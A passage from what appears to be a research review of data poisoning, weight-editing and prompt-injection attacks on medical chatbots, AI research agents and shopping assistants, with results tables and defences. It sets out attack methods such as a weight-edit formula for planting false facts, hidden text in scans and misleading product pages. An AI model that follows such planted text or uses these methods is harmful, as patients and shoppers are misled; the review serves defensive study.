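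These are strong results about how models learn, but they do not show a working attack on a commercial product. Developers train a raw model further to make it a helpful and safe assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive a realistic version of this training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Making a model produce gibberish is also of little use to anyone except a saboteur. The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, and they do not know whether more complicated behaviour would take more documents.

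Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested an attack closer to advertising. They fine-tuned BioGPT, a small model trained on biomedical literature, on 65,000 anonymised notes about breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic. They also trained versions of it on examples whose answers included a chosen term. One aim was to make the model suggest mesna, which is not a painkiller, instead of Tylenol for pain. The poisoned models used the planted terms much more often than the clean ones did, and standard measures of text quality did not distinguish their answers from normal output. The attacker in this experiment could contribute training examples but had no access to the model. BioGPT has the design of GPT-2, a model from 2019, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems.

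### Changing a finished model

Someone who can get at the model file can plant a false fact directly. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, made use of the way a language model stores associations. Part of the model works roughly like a lookup table. A list of numbers k represents a subject, such as insulin, and a grid of weights W turns it into a second list, v, that carries a fact about it. To make the same subject produce a false fact v*, an attacker changes the weights. The simplest version of the change is

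W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

With the new weights, k produces v*. A subject whose vector is at right angles to k produces the same result as before, which is why such a change can leave the rest of the model's knowledge nearly intact.

Han and colleagues altered about 1.1 per cent of a model's weights and tested the method on 1,025 false biomedical statements. The models came to prefer the false statement to the true one, even when the researchers reworded the question, and a general measure of language ability did not change. The effect on exam questions was less complete. Llama-3 8B changed its answers to 36 per cent of 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing exam after the researchers planted related falsehoods in the model.

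An outsider normally cannot replace a hospital's model file. However, Han and colleagues describe how research groups commonly download a model from a public repository, adapt it and upload their version for others. One tampered upload could reach every hospital that builds on it. Their example is a drug company that would profit if a model falsely presented beta-blockers as the only first-choice treatment for high blood pressure.

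The owner of a system doesn't need to edit its weights to manipulate it. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave several models real patients' notes and tried to make them discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations or order unnecessary tests. They either added malicious instructions to the prompt or fine-tuned the model on poisoned answers. The table shows how often OpenAI's GPT-4o made each recommendation, in per cent.

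| Recommendation | Unaltered model | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 88.1 | 6.5 | 99.5 | 20.4 |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0 | 61.2 | 0.5 | 60.2 |
| CT scan | 64.2 | 90.0 | 75.0 | 92.0 |
| MRI scan | 29.9 | 93.5 | 45.5 | 97.0 |

Newer models were no safer, and Llama-3.3 70B was easier to corrupt than the older Llama-2 models. Malicious prompts were least effective on a medical model that followed all instructions poorly. Ordinary tests again revealed little of the damage. The version of GPT-4o trained to recommend dangerous drugs scored 80.2 per cent on one set of medical exam questions, compared with 80.8 per cent for the clean version, although the gap on another set was 6.5 points.

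Fine-tuning attacks needed far more poisoned examples here than in the work of Souly and colleagues. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect kept growing until about three-quarters of the examples were poisoned. The likely reason for the difference is that a backdoor depends on a trigger that clean examples never contain, so they don't correct it. An attacker who wants the model to give ordinary patients bad advice has to outweigh the good advice in the rest of the data.

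A system's owner can write its standing instructions and supply most of its fine-tuning data, which few outsiders could do. A company that sells clinical software and also earns money from MRI scans could profit by adding a few sentences to the software's prompt. Recommending an MRI for 94 patients in 100 would soon attract an auditor's attention, so a company trying to avoid detection would aim for a smaller increase.

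### Who could poison the training data?

Almost anyone can contribute text to the web pages used to train some models. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of the text of Wikipedia, which would poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical training set. That is 270 times the share poisoned in the experiment by Alber's team. A drug company trying this would still not know which developers would collect its text, whether their filters would remove it, or when a model trained on it would reach doctors. The long and uncertain delays make the investment unattractive, even though the text costs little.

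Hospital staff can poison training data more directly. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, note that radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators all handle training data as part of their jobs. They estimate that a hospital would commonly need six to twelve months to notice poisoning. In their most elaborate scenario, hired patients recite scripted medical histories to an AI note-taker, which fills the hospital's records with false cases. They estimate that this would cost $50,000 to $200,000 and know of no case in which it has happened.

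All eight of their scenarios are hypothetical, and the motives they list include sabotage and ideology as well as money. A technician seems unlikely to profit from a classifier that starts missing pneumonia a year later. A supplier with a product to sell has a clearer reason to wait that long for an attack to take effect.

### Corrupted reference material

Poisoned reference material takes effect as soon as a system looks it up, so it doesn't have to survive any training. Yang, Zheng and colleagues used their altered images in such an attack on a system that receives a patient's image, finds the most similar image in a database, and passes the accompanying text to a language model as evidence. They added 40 poisoned entries, less than 1 per cent of the database, each pairing an altered image with a misleading text. Since a good model may reject an obvious medical error, they chose mistakes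 that a doctor might make, such as calling a serious finding moderate or replacing viral pneumonia with a disease that looks similar on an X-ray.

Across five models, including GPT-5, performance fell by an average of 8.78 per cent compared with the same system using a clean database, but the drop varied widely between tasks. On one set of yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, GPT-5's score fell from 93.9 to between 92.0 and 93.5, depending on the search software. On the classification of bowel tissue, it fell from 92.0 to between 68.6 and 77.4. The scores are scaled so that guessing earns zero, and GPT-5 scored zero on the tissue cases where the system had retrieved a poisoned entry. The overall drop was smaller because many searches returned clean entries.

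The attacker needed permission to add entries to the database and a sample of images like those in it, but no access to the model or to doctors' questions. The attack would be harder at a hospital that lets only a few trusted staff edit its collection than at one that imports material from outside. The experiment measured general damage to accuracy, which rarely benefits a seller. A company would want the false text to favour its own drug or test.

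AI research agents can fetch reference material from sites where anyone can publish. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026), in *Distributed Denial of Science*, tested what happens when one of the available datasets is rigged. They took real datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars, and altered each to support a false conclusion. They asked three agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to research the topics. They didn't mention a dataset in the request, and the agents searched public data platforms on their own. To avoid spreading false data, the researchers kept the rigged versions in private repositories that looked public to the agents.

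The agents retrieved the rigged dataset in 84 per cent of 450 runs. They presented the false conclusion without caveat in just under half of all runs and flagged the manipulation in only 6 per cent. The attack's success rate ranged from 31 per cent for Codex to 62 per cent for Gemini. Sometimes an agent found both versions and criticised the methods behind the genuine one. Asking for a more critical analysis made the attack less successful, but only because the agents then chose other datasets; they did not get better at recognising the rigged one.

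None of the five topics was medical, but the same motive could easily exist in medicine. Gyevnár and colleagues compare the attack to the tobacco industry's campaign to create doubt about lung cancer. That campaign required paid scientists and ghostwritten papers, whereas an upload with a misleading description costs almost nothing, and honest researchers who use it then publish the false result under their own names. The main uncertainty is whether agents would find a real upload as often as they found the ones in the experiment.

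Gyevnár and colleagues tested a simple precaution. They warned the agents that someone might have tampered with a dataset, and had them look for papers that cited it, compare it with related data and check it for statistical oddities. The attack's full success rate fell to zero and detection rose to 77 per cent, although the agents still used the rigged data in 40 per cent of runs. The attackers in this test did not adapt their datasets to pass the checks, for example by making the false numbers agree with other sources.

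## Laboratory experiments on chatbots that give medical advice

A poisoned model or database can mislead everyone who uses it, but an attacker can also mislead a single patient by inserting text into that patient's conversation, without changing the model or its reference material. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) measured how often inserted text makes a chatbot recommend a useless or dangerous treatment.

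### Ginseng, opioids and thalidomide

The researchers wrote 12 scenarios in which a simulated patient describes a complaint and asks for treatment, and the attacker wants the chatbot to recommend a particular substance. Some of the substances were dangerous. Thalidomide, for example, was the target for nausea in pregnancy, and it can cause severe birth defects. In five scenarios the target was red ginseng, a supplement that anyone can buy. These scenarios come closest to a commercial attack, because a seller could profit whenever a patient followed the advice.

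Each conversation had six turns: the complaint, an assessment, a request for treatment, the main recommendation, a question about safety, and follow-up advice. The researchers' software added the attacker's text to the patient's message at the third turn. They counted the attack as a success if the chatbot made the unsafe recommendation at the fourth. They used three small commercial models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, and ran every scenario three times on each, both with and without the added text:

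12 scenarios × 3 models × 3 runs × 2 conditions = 216 dialogues

The attacks used two strategies. In seven scenarios, the added text used details of the patient's condition to make the product look like a natural choice. In the other five, which involved some of the most dangerous advice, it cited invented research reviews or treatment guidelines and attributed them to reputable sources. The first strategy succeeded in 60 of 63 dialogues and the second in 42 of 45. We can't tell from these results which strategy is stronger, because the researchers never tried both on the same scenario.

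The chatbots recommended the attacker's choice in 102 of 108 dialogues with added text, compared with 4 of 108 without it. The table breaks down the attacked dialogues by substance.

| Substance | Patient's situation | Main recommendation | Follow-up advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ginseng | Diabetes, high blood pressure, cancer treatment, rectal bleeding, infection in pregnancy | 45 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
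| Oxycodone, an opioid | Cough, cough with fever, tension headache, toothache | 33 of 36 | 18 of 36 |
| Thalidomide, or methotrexate with ginseng | Pregnancy | 15 of 18 | 11 of 18 |
| Meperidine, an opioid | Depression treated with a drug that interacts dangerously with it | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

In 75 of the 108 dialogues, the chatbots still gave the bad advice after the patient asked about safety. The ginseng recommendation persisted most often, perhaps because there was less reason to withdraw a mild recommendation than a dangerous one. The oxycodone figure overstates the lasting effect of the attack, because even without any added text, the chatbots gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at the last turn in 10 of 36 dialogues.

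The paper swaps its results for extremely harmful and highly harmful dialogues. It reports success in 33 of 36 extremely harmful dialogues and 42 of 45 highly harmful ones, but it lists five extreme scenarios and four high ones. With nine dialogues per scenario, there were 45 extreme dialogues and 36 high ones. The failures confirm the swap. All six occurred with Claude 3 Haiku, three involving thalidomide, which the researchers rated extremely harmful, and three involving oxycodone for coughs, which they rated highly harmful. The correct success rates are therefore 42 of 45 (93.3 per cent) for extreme harm and 33 of 36 (91.7 per cent) for high harm. The abstract gives 91.7 per cent for extreme harm, which slightly understates the result.

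A larger limitation is that the 108 attacked dialogues repeat only 12 scenarios. They are strong evidence that these attacks worked on these models, but weaker evidence of how often a new attack would work. Lee and colleagues also tested general-purpose models in a simulation, without a clinician to review the advice.

### Larger models and a hijacked browser

In October 2025 the same team tested the thalidomide scenario on three leading models of the time. They simulated malicious code in the patient's browser, such as a compromised extension, that adds hidden instructions to the first message before it reaches the model. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended thalidomide in all five runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. In the remaining run, Claude began to use the injected material and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended the drug without the attack.

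The new result is weak evidence that the larger Claude model was less safe than Claude 3 Haiku, which had refused thalidomide all three times. The two tests are hard to compare because the researchers had also refined the attack and moved it to the start of the conversation. They also ran each model only five times, and even five successes out of five are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate as low as 48 per cent.

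The threat model is another weakness, because an attacker who controls the patient's browser could change the answer on the screen without manipulating the chatbot. Prompt injection can produce fluent advice that fits the patient, and replies that support it when the patient asks questions, but the attacker could also get such text from his own model and display that instead. Prompt injection would therefore be convenient for a ginseng seller with a malicious browser extension, but not necessary.

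The experiment is more informative about attackers who control only part of a model's input. A seller who can insert a false guideline into a hospital's reference collection can't edit the chatbot's reply, so the attack works only if the model follows the guideline. However, Lee and colleagues put their text in the patient's message, and a model may respond differently to a retrieved document.

### Instructions hidden in medical images

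An attacker can use a scan from an outside clinic to attack an AI system without controlling anyone's browser. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this on vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. They collected images from 18 patients with confirmed, easily visible cancers. The images included liver scans, photographs of melanomas, pictures from inside the digestive tract, and microscope images of stained tissue.

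The researchers asked each model to describe the image and fill in a short report. The injected instruction told the model to name the organ but call it healthy. The researchers put this instruction in the written prompt, as text within the image, or in another image shown just beforehand. To make text in an image hard to notice, they used either a tiny font or almost black letters on a black background, the usual background of a radiology scan.

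The researchers made 594 attacks on four models. They excluded a fifth, Gemini 1.5, because its safeguards prevented it from interpreting radiology images. The table shows the percentage of answers that missed the cancer, for all attack methods combined.

| Model | No injected instruction | Injected instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 70 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 89 |
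| Reka Core | 41 | 92 |

Clusmann and colleagues measure the attack's success only by the increase in missed cancers. On this basis, GPT-4o was the most vulnerable, at 67 per cent, and Claude 3 Opus the least, at 33 per cent.

Hiding the text weakened the attack on some models but not others. GPT-4o and Reka Core followed faint or tiny text about as often as large, clear text. With the near-black letters, however, the rate of missed cancers fell from 69 to 14 per cent for Claude 3 Opus and from 58 to 33 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, probably because these two models often failed to read the letters. If so, their resistance might disappear as models get better at reading images.

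The team also tried reminding the models to follow high ethical standards, and having a second copy of each model check the first copy's answer for signs of an attack. The reminder reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8 to 27.8 per cent. Neither measure helped the other three models, even when the two were combined.

This attack is much easier than the tumour removal by Mirsky and colleagues, because anyone with an image editor can add a line of dark text. But the tumour stays in the image, so the attack fails if a radiologist also looks at it. Even without an attack, the four models missed between 17 and 41 per cent of obvious cancers, so they would have been a poor choice for working alone.

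The experiment also provides little evidence about attacks for profit. Clusmann and colleagues list criminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and hostile states as possible attackers. An applicant for life insurance might want a model to overlook his cancer, but a clinic that bills for treatment would usually want it to report a disease that isn't there. All 18 images showed real cancers, so the study did not test whether hidden text can make a model diagnose a disease the patient doesn't have. The models date from 2024, and their makers have since replaced them.

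### Planted text in records and guidelines

Experiments published in 2026 moved the attack into the documents that a medical system reads. *The Model Knows Better* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) added one passage to the end of each of 591 case questions from the US medical licensing exam. Each passage argued for a randomly chosen wrong answer. Only two of the eight types of passage gave the model an instruction. The other six used persuasion, for example by presenting the wrong answer as the consensus of a team of specialists.

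The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the attack. Qwen3.8-27B changed to the attacker's answer on 28.7 per cent of these questions and Llama-3.3-70B on 52.2 per cent. In one example, a note that cited expert consensus changed the advice for a newborn exposed to HIV from preventive medication to reassurance. A note like this is hard to filter out because it contains no command and resembles doctors' ordinary notes in medical records.

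Some developers build teams of AI agents that discuss a case before deciding, so that the agents can correct each other's mistakes. Sakib and colleagues tested two such designs. With Qwen, the attack worked in 26.8 per cent of cases against one team and 21.7 per cent against the other, slightly less often than against a single model. With Llama, it worked in 60.9 per cent of cases against one team, more often than against the single model. All the agents read the same planted passage, so most could make the same mistake and outvote the rest.

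When a system had followed the planted text, the researchers asked the same model to check that text separately against the patient's symptoms and test results. The model rejected it in 84 to 89 per cent of these cases. The models therefore fail partly because nobody asks them to check a claim before they use it.

*MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026) measured how much harm the resulting answers could do. It compared attacks in the user's question with attacks in a retrieved document, such as a false guideline update, on 13 models with public parameters. An AI judge rated each answer's potential harm from 0 to 4. The table gives the range across models, in per cent, without any added defence.

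| Place of the attack | Moderate harm or worse | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|
| User's question | 74.6–100 | 64.2–98.5 |
| Retrieved document | 53.1–92.2 | 1.6–64.1 |

Planted documents often misled the models but produced severely harmful answers much less often. With Qwen-2.5 32B, for example, 59.4 per cent of the answers were at least moderately harmful, but only 1.6 per cent were severely harmful. Many of the moderate cases involved misleading framing or citations rather than dangerous orders. Where the attack was placed may not fully explain the difference between the two sets of attacks, because the researchers built one set from medical exam questions and the other from questions about research evidence.

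The harm ratings are also approximate. About 27 per cent of the main judge's ratings of attacked answers were unusable, and the researchers counted those answers as unsafe. Other AI judges agreed with the main one in only 75 to 79 per cent of cases on whether a planted document had caused severe harm. The models were mostly from 2023 and 2024.

Severe harm matters most to patients, but the severity of harm is a poor measure of an attacker's profit. A chatbot that exaggerates the evidence for a supplement may do little physical damage and still produce a sale. In the experiment by Lee, Jun and colleagues, the attack always succeeded in getting chatbots to recommend ginseng for diabetes or high blood pressure, which counted as only moderate harm.

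### Agents with access to patient records

A chatbot's bad advice needs a patient or doctor to act on it, whereas an agent can enter a diagnosis or order a test itself. Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, attacked a working application that writes medical reports, using invented patient records and five small commercial models. The baseline version copied the design of an existing application. Kearns tried 20 attacks by each of three routes on every model, which makes 100 trials per route:

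- Altering the request on the user's own computer succeeded in 59 per cent of trials.
- Writing instructions in a free-text field of the patient record succeeded in 42 per cent.
- Planting them in the notes attached to reference X-rays succeeded in 31 per cent.

Tampering on the user's side is a more serious problem here than in the thalidomide experiment. The application built its prompts from data held on the user's computer and reused one conversation for several requests. A logged-in user could therefore obtain another patient's report, which they couldn't do just by changing the text on their own screen.

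Attack text in the patient record was most effective at changing the diagnosis. It altered or suppressed a finding of Covid-19 in 77 per cent of the 30 trials that attempted this. Attempts to extract patient data or the system's hidden instructions succeeded in only 13 per cent of trials across the record and X-ray routes combined. Writing a diagnosis, even a false one, is part of the agent's normal job, so the model is probably less likely to refuse. Kearns ran each attack only once per model and tested only five small models, which can't represent the whole market.

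In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models across 14 fields of work, including medicine. Their medical agents could read simulated patient records, request tests, recommend drugs and prepare bills. Some attacks were indirect and came from a third party, while others came from the user. The table gives the percentage of medical attacks that succeeded. The names in brackets, such as OpenClaw and Claude Code, refer to the software that ran each model as an agent.

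| Model | Third-party attacker | User as attacker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenClaw) | 19.1 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 37.5 | 60.4 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 47.2 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenClaw) | 48.2 | 43.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google ADK) | 49.1 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Claude Code) | 51.7 | 75.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (OpenAI Agents SDK) | 62.1 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (OpenClaw) | 65.9 | 81.0 |

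Attacks that raised costs were among the easiest to carry out. Third-party attackers got GPT-5.4 to choose an unnecessarily expensive drug in 86.2 per cent of attempts and an expensive test in 84.6 per cent. Attempts to make agents order an absurd number of tests failed every time with most models. Chen and colleagues explain that a doctor could defend one extra scan or a brand-name drug, while a long list of pointless tests is obviously wrong.

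When a user told the agents, without any clever attack, to prescribe a drug to which the patient was allergic, they complied in roughly 47 per cent of cases on average. Plain requests for unnecessary personal data never succeeded. One plausible reason is that developers train models heavily to protect privacy, whereas prescribing a drug despite an allergy can look like a doctor's judgement.

These rates do not predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. An automated attacker had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1, and the researchers kept attacks that worked and replayed them unchanged on the other agents. This selection probably raises the rates above those of a typical first attempt, although an attacker who adapted to each agent might succeed even more often.

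Many of the attacks also required access that a drug company's marketing department would lack. Some changed the descriptions of the agent's tools or the instruction files it loads for particular tasks. Across all 14 fields, attacks through instruction files succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 83.3 per cent of cases, compared with 22.2 per cent for text planted in the emails, records and other data the agent read. A seller who can only get a misleading document into a patient's file should expect a success rate closer to the lower figure.

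## Laboratory experiments on product rankings and shopping assistants

Manipulating product rankings takes less access than most attacks on medical systems, because online sellers already write much of what a shopping assistant reads.

### How an assistant picks a product

Suppose a shopper with asthma asks an assistant for a bedroom air purifier with a true HEPA filter, which traps very fine particles. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps that follow. A language model turns the request into search queries, which software sends to an engine such as Google, Bing or Amazon. The engine returns a list of products with their names, prices, descriptions and reviews. The model reads the list, ranks the products and writes a recommendation. If the assistant is an agent with permission to buy,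 it also adds the top-ranked product to the basket.

A seller can try to get a page into the search results, which is ordinary search engine optimisation, or change the text that the model reads once the page is there. Most experiments test only the second method, because the researchers give the model a ready-made list.

The order of that list matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues took the last of ten Amazon results for each of their products and found that, with its text unaltered, it never reached the assistant's top five. They describe the effect with a formula:

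log P(first place) = f − λk + c

Here f measures how well the product's text suits the request, k is the product's position in the search results, λ is the penalty for each position, and c is a constant. A seller can raise f even without improving k.

A seller can try to raise his product's ranking honestly, by making true and relevant facts easier to find without removing the drawbacks. He can also mislead the model, for example by leaving out a drawback, claiming a feature the product lacks, or presenting his own page as an independent test. Or he can use indirect prompt injection to tell the model to rank his product first.

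Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term "generative engine optimisation" in a 2024 paper that tested whether milder methods, such as adding statistics and quotations to a source, made it more visible in AI-generated answers. That year, Kumar and Lakkaraju used computed strings of text to raise a product's rank in a model's recommendations, and Nestaas and colleagues ran their camera experiment with hidden instructions. These studies mostly measured visibility, so they could not show how often shoppers would end up with an unsuitable product.

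### A flawed product climbs a list of ten

Suppose a search for an air purifier returns nine suitable models, followed in tenth place by one without a HEPA filter. In a simplified version of the formula, the assistant ranks each product by its text score minus 0.4 for every position in the search results. All the scores in this example are invented. The nine suitable purifiers each have a text score of 3, so their totals run from 2.6 for the first result down to −0.6 for the ninth. The table shows what happens as the seller of the tenth purifier rewrites its product page.

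| Seller's page | Text score | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with a note that the filter is not true HEPA | 1.0 | −3.0 | 10th |
| Note about the filter removed | 3.0 | −1.0 | 10th |
| Questions and answers added that call it a top choice | 5.2 | 1.2 | 5th |
| Page restyled as an independent buyer's guide | 7.0 | 3.0 | 1st |

The purifier and the nine other pages stay the same throughout. The effects of real techniques don't add up this neatly, and some techniques work less well combined than alone.

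### How often flawed products win

In *SafeGEO*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often such rewriting produces a bad recommendation. They wrote 600 shopping requests, 100 for each of six product types, including air purifiers, baby monitors and office chairs. ChatGPT's shopping research tool found about 20 candidate products for each request and web pages about them. GPT-5.5 then recorded which candidates met the shopper's hard requirements, such as a price limit or a type of filter. The models under test never saw these records.

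For each request, the researchers randomly chose three target products that were not among the right answers. Of these targets, 97 per cent broke at least one hard requirement. They rewrote one seller's page at a time and left everything else unchanged. They used 22 variants, eight of which imitated pages that a seller might plausibly publish, such as a buyer's guide or a comparison note. As a control, they wrote an honest page in the same layout that still mentioned the product's drawback. The table gives percentages for this control and for the average of the eight realistic attacks.

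| Model | Target in top three: honest page | Target in top three: attack | First choice breaks a requirement: honest page | First choice breaks a requirement: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.4 | 79.6 | 16.9 | 75.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 8.1 | 78.3 | 24.2 | 83.7 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 12.7 | 90.9 | 41.1 | 90.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.6 | 72.6 | 23.0 | 73.4 |

The most successful single attack put the target in Devstral's top three 95.9 per cent of the time, a rise of 83.2 percentage points. A comparison note that left out the drawback produced the largest increase in how often a model's first choice broke a hard requirement, 63.8 percentage points for Qwen.

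One of the air purifiers lacked a verified HEPA filter. When the seller's page disclosed this, Gemma left the purifier out of its top three, citing the filter. When the page was rewritten as a list of questions and answers that omitted the drawback, Gemma ranked the purifier first, citing its low price and ozone-free operation. Both points were true, but the shopper had also asked for a HEPA filter.

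Wen and colleagues also tested seven techniques separately. The table shows how often, in per cent, each one put the target in the top three.

| Technique used alone | Gemma | Qwen | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out the drawback | 68.9 | 55.3 | 80.4 |
| Prominent layout, such as ready-made answers | 62.5 | 72.8 | 85.6 |
| Vague ratings, benchmarks or expert language | 52.2 | 49.2 | 78.2 |
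| Posing as an independent source | 47.3 | 49.1 | 83.1 |
| False claim to meet the requirement | 44.8 | 66.0 | 74.0 |
| Praise that has little to do with the request | 42.2 | 28.8 | 71.4 |
| Command addressed to the AI | 19.2 | 21.7 | 83.2 |

Manipulation often worked without a false claim. With Gemma and Devstral, leaving out the drawback worked better than making a false claim. The prominent layout worked even though the drawback was still on the page.

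Commands inside source documents were the weakest technique with Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek, probably partly because the researchers told every model in their standard prompt to ignore such commands. Commands might succeed more often if a developer leaves out that instruction. Devstral, the weakest model overall, was easily misled by commands even with the instruction in place.

The models' citations help to explain the failures. When Gemma's citations shifted towards the misleading page, it overlooked the target product's flaw in 54.1 per cent of answers, compared with 6.7 per cent otherwise. Even when Gemma recognised the flaw, the product still reached the top three in 58.6 per cent of answers.

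The most effective countermeasure in the study was to make the model list the evidence for and against each product before ranking any of them. This reduced how often the target ranked in the top three from 78.3 to 39.1 per cent with Qwen and from 79.6 to 49.9 per cent with Gemma, but only from 90.9 to 73.2 per cent with Devstral. Asking for a short reason and citations with each recommendation did not reliably help, and it made the problem worse with Qwen. Adding a reminder to disregard commands made little difference, as one would expect when most of the attacks relied on slanted evidence.

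The rates of broken requirements are approximate. Two people checked a sample of 60 requests and agreed with GPT-5.5 in 75 to 79 per cent of cases on whether a product met a requirement. They agreed with each other about as often, so many of the disputed cases were probably hard to settle from the available pages. Labelling errors can't explain jumps of 50 points or more, because the same labels applied before and after the attack.

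### Why the size of the effect varies so much

Researchers have tested most ranking attacks on different products, with different prompts and scores. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-BENCH*, compared 15 methods under the same conditions. (Aggarwal and colleagues had used almost the same name for an unrelated set of search queries.) Each of 729 items, mostly products, took a turn as the target in a list of seven to ten. The model ranked each list in ten shuffled orders, and the researchers took the target's median place. They measured the gain as

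(place before − place after) / (length of list − 1)

A move from last to first scores 1. In a list of ten, a score of 0.1 means a rise of just under one place.

The choice of scoring script mattered more than most differences between methods. Nimase and colleagues used two scripts to score texts produced by an existing attack, StealthRank. The average gain was 0.25 with StealthRank's own script and 0.05 with the shared one. For one group of products, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03. Among other things, the scripts differed in how they worded the request, formatted the product list and handled product order. The researchers did not test these differences separately, so it is unclear which caused the drop.

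Knowing more about the model did not help attackers who didn't know the platform's prompt. Strings computed from the parameters of the main test model, Llama-3.1-8B, gained at most 0.031, while simple rewrites by a language model with no access to the ranking system gained up to 0.125. A program that repeatedly proposed additions, tested them on the ranking system and built on the best ones scored highest, at 0.179. It needed about 74 trials per product and moved 24 per cent of targets into first place.

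Nimase and colleagues then tried to filter out the altered texts. One filter looked for promotional words and phrases. The other used a second language model to estimate whether a description was meant to influence a ranking rather than inform a buyer. Each filter wrongly flagged about 6 per cent of the original descriptions. The table converts the average gains into places in a list of ten and counts a flagged text as no gain, because the platform would restore the original.

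| Method | No filter | Judge | Word filter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated trials, text by Llama | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Repeated trials, text by Qwen | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Rewrite combining several styles | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Added statistics | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| More authoritative tone | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| StealthRank string | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The two filters caught different texts, so using both caught more than either alone, but it also wrongly flagged about 10 per cent of honest descriptions. A third filter, which looked for unnatural language, caught only the computed strings. Filters also need adjusting for each catalogue. A threshold set on four of the product collections to flag 5 per cent of honest descriptions flagged 43 per cent in the fifth. None of the attackers had tried to beat the judge, so these results may be too optimistic.

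Jin and colleagues report a much larger effect. Their program writes a passage promoting a product, adds it to the listing, checks the new ranking and revises the passage until the ranking is close to the desired one. With the better of two styles for each model, the program moved the last of ten products into first place in an average of 80.3 per cent of trials across GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3.

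One style imitated a customer's review and the other imitated a shopper's reasoning. Twenty people judged whether texts had been manipulated. They flagged 62.1 per cent of the reasoning passages but only 18.4 per cent of the fake reviews, not much more than the 12.0 per cent of unaltered texts they flagged by mistake.

The 80 and 24 per cent figures could both be right, because the two studies used different methods. Jin and colleagues used large commercial models to write the passages, whereas the other study used an 8-billion-parameter model. Jin and colleagues also chose only products at the bottom of the list, and the studies differed in their shuffling and scoring. Because the script alone can change a result so much, a seller could not safely predict their own gain from either figure.

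### Agents that buy

When an AI agent buys products instead of only recommending them, its preferences turn directly into sales. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They asked Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to buy something suitable for a typical person, such as a fitness watch or toothpaste. They randomly varied the products' positions, badges, prices, ratings and numbers of reviews across 500 versions of each product page, so they could measure how these changes affected the agents' choices.

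The researchers fitted a standard model of choice, in which each feature multiplies the odds that the agent picks a product. A product with a 10 per cent chance has odds of 1 to 9. For Claude, an "Overall Pick" badge multiplied the odds by e^1.06, or about 2.9:

2.9 × 1/9 ≈ 0.32, which is a chance of 0.32 / 1.32 ≈ 24 per cent

The table shows the new percentage chance that each agent will choose a product it would otherwise choose 10 per cent of the time. The first row comes from the same calculation, applied to the published coefficients.

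| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move from bottom row to top row | 27.4 | 24.0 | 13.5 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3 | 19.9 | 42.6 |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7.9 |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4 | 20.3 | 16.0 |

Position had a large effect on the agents' choices, although it doesn't indicate a product's quality. Different agents favoured different columns. Telling them to ignore position barely helped, and they showed similar preferences when given a plain text list instead of a web page. The "Sponsored" label slightly reduced sales, but in a real shop the seller pays for a better position, which may more than offset the lost sales.

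Whoever controls the page layout and the badges therefore has more power over these agents than most sellers do. With Gemini as the agent, a seller with the "Overall Pick" badge could charge 138 per cent more and sell just as often. A platform that sold such a badge without disclosing it would be rigging its own system for a paying third party, as Practice Fusion did with its prescribing alerts.

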